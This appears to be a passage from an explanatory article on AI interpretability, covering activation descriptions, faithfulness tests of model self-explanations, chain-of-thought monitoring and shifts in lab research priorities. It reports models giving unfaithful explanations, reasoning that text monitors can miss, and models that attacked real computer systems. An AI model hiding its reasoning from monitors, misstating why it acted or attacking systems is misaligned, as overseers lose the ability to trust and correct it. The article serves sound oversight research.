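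The descriptions have been most convincing as leads for further investigation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the reply. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. The researchers then found such examples, so the confirmation came from the training data, as it did with LIME and the word "Posting".

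*LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Users can then choose what to ask about, but the training requires examples with known answers.

### When the model explains itself

The easiest way to get an explanation in sentences is to ask the model why it gave its answer, which requires no access to its internals. The reply is usually fluent but may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

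Sun describes a common test of whether a model's explanation is faithful. The experimenter inserts a word into the input, and if the answer changes, the explanation should mention that word. Suppose a language model approves a loan application, then refuses it when the experimenter adds that the applicant is "divorced". If the model attributes the refusal to low income, its explanation is unfaithful. If it mentions the divorce, the test is less conclusive. Critics whom Sun cites argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, since the explanation and the answer could come from different internal processes.

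Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, known as a chain of thought. Strictly, this isn't a post-hoc explanation, because the text can affect the answer, but it can still justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Some tests of faithfulness alter the written steps and check whether the answer changes, while others remove the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights. Sun trained models to do well on one faithfulness measure at a time and found that the gains didn't consistently carry over to the others. The knowledge-removal tests also have a problem, since other researchers found that removing irrelevant or scrambled material could change the scores too.

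Tying self-explanations to a smaller domain can improve them. Sun and co-authors developed CLUE, which finds pairs of spans where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, then steers the model to refer to those spans when explaining its uncertainty. The explanations were more faithful by their measure, and people generally rated them as more helpful and less repetitive. Readers can check the spans, but the spans don't guarantee that the rest of the explanation is true.

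Readers seem to check explanations when they can. In another study in Sun's thesis, people were given a model's fact-checking verdicts with explanations, could also consult the evidence, and decided whether to accept the verdicts. They used the evidence more than any other source of information, and sometimes it helped them spot a persuasive explanation that contradicted the documents. Because the evidence was easy to reach, the study can't show how well the explanations would have worked alone.

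### Anthropic's change of priorities

Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A monitor that reads only text would miss more of what such models compute.

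Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey explains that over the past year the team has shifted towards research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the concern about unwritten reasoning and a growing need to find out why models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems. Both problems call for tools that inspect a model's activations directly, and Anthropic used the text descriptions this way when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Because the descriptions can contain false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for their themes and checking any hypothesis by other methods.

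Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Other researchers still pursue the original goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler circuits (small groups of components that carry out a task) that also pass rigorous tests of faithfulness. If that continues for whole models, it would improve both fidelity and readability.
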